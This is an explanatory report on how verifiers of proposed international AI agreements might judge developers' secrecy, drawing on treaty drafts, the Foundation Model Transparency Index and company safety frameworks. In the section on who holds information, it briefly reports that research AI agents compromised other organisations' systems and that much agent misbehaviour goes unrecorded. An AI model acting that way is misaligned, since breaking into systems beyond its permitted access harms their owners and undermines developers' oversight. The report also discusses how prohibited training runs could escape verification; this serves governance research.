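# Normal secrecy of frontier AI developers as a baseline for judging non-cooperation

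## Why secrecy alone does not show a breach

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. They all keep secrets, including how much computing a training run took, what data went into it, and which methods worked. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit this development or attach conditions to it. Any such agreement needs a verifier to judge whether the parties comply, which could be an international body or a government relying on its own information. Either one will encounter a lot of secrecy and have to decide how much of it to count against a developer.

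Suppose an agreement bars any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that limit; the rest of this case is invented. A developer releases a model that is plainly better than its last one, and the verifier writes to ask how many operations went into training it. The developer declines to answer, and its lawyers write that the figure is commercially confidential.

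Suppose the true figure is 6 × 10^23, inside the limit. The developer still has a good reason to hide it, because anyone can test a released model, and someone who also knows how much computing the training used can work out how good the developer's methods are. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a rival that learned the developer had matched its own model with a third of the computing would know that it was about a year behind in its methods.

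Now suppose the true figure is 3 × 10^24. The lawyers send the same letter.

If compliant developers refuse to answer nearly every time, a refusal is only weak evidence of a breach, even though a developer in breach would almost certainly refuse or lie. An answer would not have settled the matter either. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it has no hidden one takes a great deal of evidence of various kinds.

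### What an agreement might limit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) starts from two possible violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets thresholds for both. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations; the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 for its V3 model. A party must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations beforehand and wait for approval. Any chip cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24. The cap on undeclared clusters therefore helps enforce the cap on training.

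Limits on research are harder to write down. *Article VIII* of another draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, restricts research on better methods for creating frontier models, training spread over many sites or adapted to consumer hardware, AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a milder agreement under which the United States and China both keep developing AI but declare every large training run in advance. It would prohibit any undeclared large run, whatever the resulting model could do. All of these are proposals, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

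The proposals also differ on who would do the checking. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors at the training site who could each withhold approval. Daley proposes a jointly run secretariat that compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when the two do not match. Governments would keep using satellites, customs records and informants, which they can do without anyone's permission.

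Inspecting for chemical weapons is simpler than inspecting for banned AI work. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, notes that sarin has no civilian use, while a single cluster of AI chips trains both medical models and cyberweapons, so finding the chips does not prove a breach. Daley adds that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who checks the permitted research may also learn about the other uses.

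Permitted and prohibited work also share staff and code. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Under a halt, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop that work but could keep serving their existing models, presumably with many of the same engineers in the same offices. A training script is the same whether the run stays below the limit or exceeds it. Prohibited research can also need very little computing capacity. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took less than eight H100s provide, which is well within the size of undeclared cluster that the draft treaty allows.

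### Baseline, departure and non-cooperation

Normal secrecy is what developers withhold in ordinary business, whether or not any agreement exists. A baseline is the recorded disclosure practice against which a verifier compares a developer's conduct. A departure occurs when a disclosure that the verifier expected from the baseline is missing, late, narrower than expected or refused. Non-cooperation is failure to give a verifier information or access that it has asked for or is owed.

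Non-cooperation and departure from normal practice can occur separately. The refusal in the invented case is non-cooperation, because the verifier asked for a figure and did not get it. Whether it is also a departure depends on past disclosures. If neither the developer nor its competitors have ever given such a figure, the verifier had no reason to expect one. If the developer published the figure in the system card of each of its last four models, the change needs explaining. (A system card is the document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards.) A departure can also happen without a request, as when a developer drops the figure from the fifth card before anyone has asked about it.

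The idea to be tested is that a departure from expected disclosure can help reveal a breach, but secrecy by itself cannot. Secrecy that all compliant developers practice cannot distinguish them from a developer that is not complying, so the verifier should discount it and look at behavior it does not explain.

A developer may depart from its usual publication practice for innocent reasons, such as a new competitor or cautious legal advice. Comparing developers with their own past practice also favors those that were always secretive. Such a developer could break the agreement from the first day without departing from its baseline, while a more open competitor would attract suspicion for shortening a table.

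Where an agreement already obliges a party to hand something over, the verifier does not need a baseline of normal secrecy. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may deny a training run if it does not get sufficient access to the training data, however secretive the industry has been. A habit of not publishing something does not excuse a party from a duty to declare it. A baseline could matter only where the agreement creates no clear duty, or where the verifier wants to know what else a failure to declare might mean.

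### Secret from whom?

In the invented case, somebody other than the developer may already know the number.

The public probably does not know the full extent of misbehaviour by AI agents, because it sees mostly what developers choose to publish. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of such misbehaviour, applies to this record the criminological term "dark figure", which refers to offences that never reach the statistics. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz complains that results from evaluations of unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the laboratories. He argues that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened. That is slightly too strong, since according to *Deviant Machines*, a dataset from the research group Transluce moved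 the earliest known agent activity from May back to March. Still, outsiders were adding to a record that came largely from the companies.

A company's own government may know more. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union has a similar rule for providers of the riskiest general-purpose models. A regulator can therefore hold a report that nobody else has read. But these rules cover incidents, so a training run that went smoothly would not trigger them, whatever its size. The government would not have learned the number in the invented case this way.

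An outside evaluator may see a model before its release and learn things about it that the public never will, but a confidentiality contract limits what the evaluator can repeat. If the evaluator's published summary omits the computing figure, the reader cannot tell whether the evaluator never saw the figure or saw it and may not publish it.

The international verifier could receive far more than any of the others. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations for every run that needs approval. It also provides for supervised access, logs of who looked at what, protection against copying, and a ban on inspectors taking data or storage devices out of the building. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* goes further by placing the verifier's own auditors inside selected organisations, with reports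 that keep sensitive information confidential as far as possible.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. An American company that gives information to this body is also giving it to the government of its Chinese competitors, and the reverse holds for a Chinese company. Reluctance to share information with the body is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

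A verifier therefore needs separate expectations for what a developer discloses to each audience. A developer that publishes nothing about its computing gives the verifier no cause for complaint if it declares everything in confidence, but turning inspectors away is cause for complaint even if the developer has published a long and candid system card.

### States sign, companies hold the information

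The parties to an agreement are states, but companies hold most of the relevant facts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party must not conduct a prohibited run or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one, and it must report private companies' runs as well as its own. Daley expects national law to bind laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters, and he notes that each has different secrets and incentives. As a precedent, the United States passed an implementing act in 1998, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, to make American firms comply.

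When the hypothetical developer declines to answer, it may be protecting its methods even though its government would happily see the figure released, or it may be willing to answer but under government orders not to. Daley says a government might fear that a monitor studying a cluster could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work.

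Governments have obstructed inspectors out of concern for their own security. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who continued to obstruct United Nations inspections because he feared they might expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that could then attack his regime. Such a motive does not rule out a hidden weapon, but it means that obstruction alone could not prove there was one.

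A verifier should respond to a company's silence differently depending on whether the company or its government is responsible for it. If the company is refusing to answer against its government's wishes, the natural next step is to ask the government to compel an answer. A government that will not do so has adopted the refusal as its own. If the government ordered the silence, pressing the company is a waste of time. The method does not work at all for a covert state project, which has no system cards or past disclosures and so no baseline to depart from. Scher considers data centres that the verifier does not know about to be the most difficult challenge.

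### Whether any proposal already uses such a baseline

No published proposal for verifying an AI agreement appears to use normal secrecy as a baseline. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, including satellite images, customs records, inspections and chips that report their own use, and Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research. None of these relies on what developers normally disclose. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check on each other, and propose mainly chip tracking, physical inspection, tests of models and whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues base verification on what parties declare, and add intelligence gathering and special hardware to detect what they leave out.

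This evidence is weaker than it looks because the documents' authors overlap heavily. Aaron Scher worked on the catalogue, the draft treaty, the report with Thiergart and the one led by Harack, and Peter Barnett worked on the draft treaty and the list of ten. A small group may not have thought of it.

Wasil and colleagues apply a baseline to hardware rather than disclosure. They would treat a sudden surge in imports of AI chips, far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, as a sign of non-compliance. Scher suggests that organisations register research plans with the verifier in advance, partly to reduce plausible deniability. Once everyone must register, unregistered work points either to a mistake by the verifier or to deliberate evasion. He also proposes testing models for gains in ability that the permitted inputs cannot explain, but would let such a result justify only further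 investigation. It would make sense to treat a missing disclosure the same way, as grounds only for further investigation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes closest to treating secrecy itself as a concern. It argues that early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical, because without them countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden projects. This is a reason to reduce secrecy, but it does not explain how to interpret the secrecy that remains.

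One likely reason for the gap is that people who draft treaties can write the duties, and a written duty is a better standard for judging conduct than a custom. This approach works less well before the duties exist. Scher and colleagues would reach their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. In those early stages the parties would have fairly few duties to a verifier, so it would have to rely heavily on ordinary disclosure.

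## Recording what developers normally withhold

A verifier that relies on ordinary disclosure needs a record of what developers normally disclose. Five items matter most for an agreement on AI development: the amount of computation used in training (compute), the training data, the model's weights, the developer's own test results, and any models the developer uses internally or has not released. Companies used to publish far more about compute and data than they do now.

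### How publication declined

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, reported that the model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It also listed the training datasets with each one's share of the mix, and put the training compute at about 3 × 10^23 operations. A verifier could have seen from the paper that the run was below the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Google was similarly open in 2017, when it published the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on.

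OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the compute and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published later that year, OpenAI said it would not be transparent about most aspects of GPT-4.

By February 2024 other companies were doing the same. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google had said little about how Gemini worked. Anthropic still promised to publish all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive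 reacted as if the question were absurd. Albergotti found one exception, Meta, but in 2025 it too released a flagship model, Llama 4, without a technical report.

The AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, found the same pattern in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter reports that developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fudan University's summary of the survey counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 came without training code and only four were fully open-source.

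Developers cut back on publishing while no agreement limited what they could train, so none of them was hiding a breach. Albergotti saw the change happen within a year or two and attributes it to the release of ChatGPT, which he says turned research results into products.

### How the Transparency Index works

The most detailed measurement of current practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, on which other products are built.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, compute and cost; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after release.

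Each indicator is a question with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer. One is whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run. A sufficient answer earns one point, with no partial credit. For Llama 4, Meta named the type of chip it had used but not how many, so it got no point for hardware.

In the spring of 2025 the team asked 23 companies to answer all 100 questions about their flagship models. Seven did, and the team compiled answers for six others from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. The remaining companies dropped out, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, which declined to take part. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

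Two team members then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. Finally, the companies saw their draft scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

A company can earn a point without making the fact public. The team awards the point if the company states that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. The team generally also awards the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly. A verifier who wants a particular number therefore has to read the company's answer as well as its score.

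The companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. Wan and colleagues divide them into three groups. IBM, Writer (which sells AI tools to businesses) and AI21 Labs averaged 78, seven companies in the middle averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Compute (of 9) | Data properties (of 5) | Open weights | Who wrote the report |
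|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | 5 | Yes | Company |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 9 | 2 | No | Company |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0 | 0 | No | Index team |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | 0 | No | Company |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 1 | 0 | No | Company |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0 | 0 | No | Company |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 4 | 1 | Yes | Index team |
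| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Company |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Index team |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | No | Index team |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | 0 | No | Index team |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 | No | Index team |

Wan and colleagues give two totals each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher totals because only those reproduce the published average.

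No 2026 edition appears to exist yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the December 2025 edition as current on 13 October 2026. Wan and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2026, so a 2026 citation of it does not refer to newer scores.

### Training compute

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how many operations their final training run took, or the total including experiments. Neither trains models near the frontier. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. The developers whose models used the most compute, by outside estimates, disclosed the least. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine compute indicators. The easiest was naming whose data centres the company had used, which nine of the 13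 companies did.

The refusal in the hypothetical case therefore matches what eleven of the thirteen companies did. Withholding a compute figure is normal for frontier developers.

Google's stated reason was that the number of operations, together with the number of parameters, could give competitors an idea of its methods, and that attackers could use such numbers to reverse-engineer the model. Google did not claim that the figure was hard to produce, and it endorsed the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped found.

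Google's worry makes sense because the quantities are linked. For models like GPT-3, a standard rule of thumb holds that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed,

where tokens are the word fragments into which the training text is cut. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly OpenAI's own figure. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third. The rule needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

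Outsiders can also estimate training compute from chip-hours. Meta did not publish the number of operations for Llama 4, but it did report that pre-training took a cumulative 7.38 million hours on H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for such counts, so the total is at most 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Chips never reach their top speed in training, and the total may cover several models. Even so, the chips would have had to average less than 4% of top speed for the total to fit under the 10^24 limit. Meta got no credit in the Index for reporting the hours, although the figure would have settled a verifier's main question.

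The research group Epoch AI does this kind of work systematically. Its database covers more than 3,200 AI systems since 1950, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that compute, model size and dataset size often have to be estimated because papers do not report them directly. Epoch records how confident it is in each estimate. Even chip hours are missing for some of the most important models. In a study of Chinese computing trends that used data from January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their scores on standard tests, and described these figures as more speculative than most of its others.

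A verifier should be very cautious with estimates of that last kind, because they assume that every developer's methods are about equally good. Suppose the developer that stayed within the limit, at 6 × 10^23 operations, has methods a year ahead of the field. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, it needs a third of the usual compute, so an estimate from its test scores would be three times too high, at 1.8 × 10^24. If the developer in breach, at 3 × 10^24, is a year behind, its estimate would be 10^24, which is exactly at the limit and lower than the compliant developer's.

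Outside estimates still show the general trend. United Nations University notes in its summary of the AI Index that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, while independent estimates of training compute have kept rising. This is probably because the developers of the largest models have stopped reporting, so the reported figures no longer describe the frontier.

### Training data

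Developers disclose less about training data than about anything else in the record. Five indicators cover the data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description is good enough for someone else to rebuild it. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, met none of the five. The most common disclosure was size, which five companies gave.

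Companies said slightly more about how they obtain data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers. IBM is also the only one that lets outside parties such as auditors see its data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

Google says it withholds details about its training data because they could help someone poison it by planting material on the web that corrupts the model. Wan and colleagues point instead to the copyright lawsuits that several developers face. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one of them. A company has little reason to publish a list of sources that claimants' lawyers could use against it, or to admit that this is why it withholds the list.

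Outsiders can check very little of this from a finished model. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a passage without reproducing it, and that people who try to extract training data recover only some of it. Someone who already has a document can look for signs that the model was trained on it by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probability it assigns to text from outside the training set. But nobody can run that test on documents they do not know about, so it can expose an omission from a list of training data but can hardly ever show that the list is complete. Questioning the model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what data workers earned. Shen and colleagues expect that checks on such claims may have to begin with complaints from consumers, workers or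 vendors.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to show outsiders all their training data, which very few have ever done. A verifier should expect even compliant companies to resist the first request, and should treat that resistance as weak evidence of non-cooperation.

### Model weights

Weights are the parameters after training, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Five of the 13 companies (IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta) released the weights of the model that the Index team scored. The others withhold theirs and sell access through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model on the developer's computers. API access was the most common form of release among models the AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source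 AI* (2026) listed the ten strongest models on one composite index, of which the top four were closed and the next four were open.

David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Albergotti, argues that anyone who downloads a model can disable its safety features and adapt it for abuse. This is an argument against publishing weights, so it gives a developer no reason to refuse a verifier who wants to test the model on the developer's own premises.

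When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can count the parameters, study the design and test the model as often as they like without the developer's permission. They cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on or how much compute the training took. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has released weights, data and training code together, so full release is possible, at least where no company depends on the model for revenue.

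Developers with open weights averaged 50 in the Index, compared with 35 for the rest, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the entire difference. The three best-known open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. None of the three published the number of operations in its final training run, and each met only the size indicator among the five on data properties. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba score poorly despite their open weights. Those two companies had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators.

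That disclosure earns only one point, but anyone who knows the size of the dataset and can count the parameters can use the rule of thumb to roughly estimate pre-training compute, provided that the developer did not go through the data several times. The openness of these three companies therefore helps a verifier check a compute limit, even though none of them states its compute. It would help much less with a limit on research methods, because the training code stays secret. IBM was the only one of the 13 to release code that others could use to train and run its model.

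### Evaluation results

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their model's capabilities at release, with Midjourney the only exception. Good results help to sell the model, so a company that suddenly published none would be acting against its own interest. Missing capability results would surprise a verifier more than a missing disclosure on any of the other four items.

Risk results are scarcer. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Those four and Amazon named the outside parties that had assessed risks, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of whether their safeguards worked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers rarely publish frontier models' results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as fairness and privacy.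 Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear liability, since a published risk can become evidence in a lawsuit.

Even the published results are hard to check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

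The overlap also complicates Scher's proposal to test models for unexplained gains in ability. A jump in a published score could come from prohibited compute or from test questions that leaked into the training data. A verifier using this method should run its own tests with questions that have never been public, which it can do through an API once the model is on sale. It cannot see tests that the developer ran and chose not to publish, or learn how many there were.

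### Internal and unreleased models

The Index has almost nothing on models that a developer keeps to itself, because the team scored each company's flagship, meaning a model already on the market, and left out developers that had released no foundation model in 2025. A company that trained a powerful system and used it only for its own research could still get a perfect score for its flagship.

A few of the Index's indicators touch on the subject. Seven companies described their stages for releasing a model. Google's begin with internal testing, then trusted outside testers, then a small share of its users. Nine companies published some kind of roadmap for coming models or products. Only DeepSeek, IBM and Writer disclosed how they divide compute among their teams, which is the closest the Index comes to measuring how much capacity goes into work the public never sees.

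Developers seldom explain their silence about unreleased models, presumably because few people expect a company to describe unfinished products. Anthropic withholds its capability findings for competitive reasons, which would also explain most of this silence. Outsiders can estimate very little about a model until it is released or an incident exposes it, as happened with the research models that compromised other organisations' systems.

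For anyone enforcing a limit on training, the most serious gap in the record is that developers do not normally disclose their internal models. A developer could carry out a prohibited run and keep the resulting model for its own use without departing from its usual publishing practice, so its public record would look the same as it did the year before.

### The inventory

The counts in this table refer to the 13 companies in the Index.

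| Item | Usually published | Usually withheld | Reason developers give | What outsiders can work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Whose data centres the developer used (9 of 13) | Operations in the final run (11 of 13 withhold it) and in experiments | Rivals and attackers could reconstruct the methods | Fair estimates from chip hours, or from parameters and tokens; poor ones from test scores |
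| Training data | Size of the dataset (5 of 13) | Sources, mix, licences, the data itself | Trade secrets; risk of poisoning. Researchers add copyright suits | Whether the model probably saw a known document; never the full list |
| Model weights | Full weights from 5 of 13; API access from the rest | Weights of the strongest models | Outside researchers cite misuse by people who remove the safeguards | Size and design if the weights are open; otherwise only behaviour |
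| Evaluation results | Capability scores (12 of 13); risk results (4 of 13) | Code and prompts, overlap with training data, tests left unpublished | Seldom stated; researchers suspect fear of liability | Ability of a released model, by testing it again |
| Internal and unreleased models | Roadmaps (9 of 13), release stages (7 of 13) | Existence, compute, abilities and test results | Competition, so far as developers give one | Almost nothing before a release or an incident |

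Developers disclose the least about the facts that a draft treaty would regulate and the most about the facts that help sell a product. A verifier relying only on public information could notice within days of a release that capability scores were missing. The absence of compute figures could seem normal for years, because most frontier developers never publish them.

### What the stated reasons are worth

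Most companies that withhold information give the same few reasons. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic wrote only a single sentence, to the effect that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive position. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators. Google did the same for 30, and in some cases added a reason specific to the question.

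A standard sentence that a company gives for 27 questions cannot help a verifier tell an innocent refusal from a guilty one. Google's particular reasons are more useful, because a verifier can ask whether each still holds once an agreement exists. Google said it did not disclose environmental impact because there is no standard way to measure it, and an agreement could supply one. The fear of data poisoning concerns publication, so it is a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential declaration. The fear of competitors still partly applies, because a confidential declaration could reach a rival's government.

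Security is a weaker reason for secrecy than companies suggest. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, although those two cite security when they decline to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can disclose security practices at that level of detail without much harm.

IBM's transparency score of 95 shows that no law or technical obstacle forces companies to be secretive, but OpenAI might lose more than IBM by publishing as much. IBM sells to businesses, which want assurances about what they are buying, and its models are small enough that a rival would learn little from the details. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. When a frontier developer refuses to disclose what IBM discloses,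 its commercial circumstances are enough to explain the refusal.

### Limits of the Index as a baseline

Wan and colleagues measured what companies tell the public, so the Index can serve as a baseline only for public documents. xAI, which scored 14 points, may have been far more open in private.

Scores also depend on how much work a company puts in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. This may be because a company can include facts that no searcher could have found, such as an organisation chart, or because companies unwilling to write a report are more secretive anyway. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as open weights or a log of changes, where it should make no difference who wrote the report. Companies that wrote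 their own reports still did better, scoring 4.6 out of six against 3.5. So some of the gap reflects real secrecy, but probably not all of it.

The effect is strongest on compute and data. For 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that had written their own reports scored any points. A zero in that part of the Index can mean that the company refused to answer, or that it never prepared answers and the team found nothing. Anthropic and DeepSeek did comment on their draft scores, so their zeros are slightly stronger evidence of withholding. A verifier building its own record should note for each item whether anyone asked the company directly.

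The total score is a poor guide to the items that matter for an agreement, because every indicator counts for one point. The indicator for a policy on deleting user data counts as much as the one for the compute used in the final training run. Anthropic has 46 points and xAI has 14, yet xAI met one of the compute indicators and Anthropic met none. The record therefore gives a verifier no grounds to expect more disclosure about compute from Anthropic than from xAI, despite Anthropic's higher total.

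The Index also covers only models that were current in May 2025, and the team rewrote most of the indicators for that edition, so comparisons with earlier years need care. It includes two Chinese companies. Wan and colleagues, who all work in the United States, acknowledge that Chinese developers may answer to their government through channels that the indicators miss. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, did not reply to the team. The Index covers only companies, so it leaves out state projects.

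## Recording what developers have promised or must disclose

The Transparency Index measures what developers usually disclose, and a developer can change its usual practice without breaking a promise. Some disclosures matter more because the developer has promised them or a law requires them.

A verifier can collect these promises and legal duties in a register, with one table for each developer and one row for each disclosure. The table needs five columns: item, audience, deadline, permitted redactions, and status (voluntary promise or law). For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The row for this duty would list the summary as the item, the public as the audience, the day of release as the deadline, and law as the status. The permitted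 redactions would be those made to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

The verifier should copy every entry from the original text, because summaries contain mistakes. The enacted text of SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, but the explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations. The law also exempts companies' reports of severe incidents from public-records requests, and from 2027 the public gets only an anonymised annual summary. According to the explainer, the public learns of these incidents after companies report them, so a verifier relying on it would wait for incident reports that developers don't have to publish.

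The record needs a separate row for each audience. Anthropic, for example, publishes a redacted version of its regular Risk Report and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. If it cut the public version but not the internal one, only the public would lose information.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

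Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers every model Anthropic has released, plus any internal model it judges significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. These include at least any internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must set out the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards, the overall level of risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also describe noteworthy changes since the previous report.

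This promise covers the internal models that the Transparency Index leaves out. It does not include a compute figure, so a verifier might not be able to tell from even a complete Risk Report whether a training run had exceeded a limit.

The other developers promise less, or less precisely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 commits the company to publishing the scope and results of its risk tests for major releases, along with its reasons for deploying the model. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 mostly concerns when Meta would stop developing or releasing a model, and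 commits the company to few specific publications. xAI's framework of August 2025 lists information that xAI may publish, so xAI could publish none of it without breaking a commitment.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). A register entry for these pledges needs a start date, the evaluators' names, a list of what they may see, and the rules on what they may publish. Without these details, a verifier could not tell whether a company was slow to start or was refusing to keep its promise.

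It could also count the wrong visit toward the pledge. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this work was separate from the pledge.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is vaguer still about disclosure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company can have good internal controls and an auditor without telling outsiders anything, so the verifier should leave the audience column blank until a signatory names an audience.

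### How precise a promise must be

Anthropic's policy makes both precise and vague promises about its Risk Reports. On timing, Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." It published its second Risk Report in August 2026, so the third is due by the end of February 2027, and outsiders can check whether it meets that deadline. On external review of the reports, its general promise is "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review". Outsiders could never show that Anthropic had stopped working toward this.

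Outsiders can recognise a departure from a promise only if the promise specifies a document, an audience and a deadline, and if they can see what triggers the deadline. A calendar date is the ideal trigger, a public release is almost as good, and a private judgment is much worse. For example, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, but only Anthropic knows whether and when it has made that determination.

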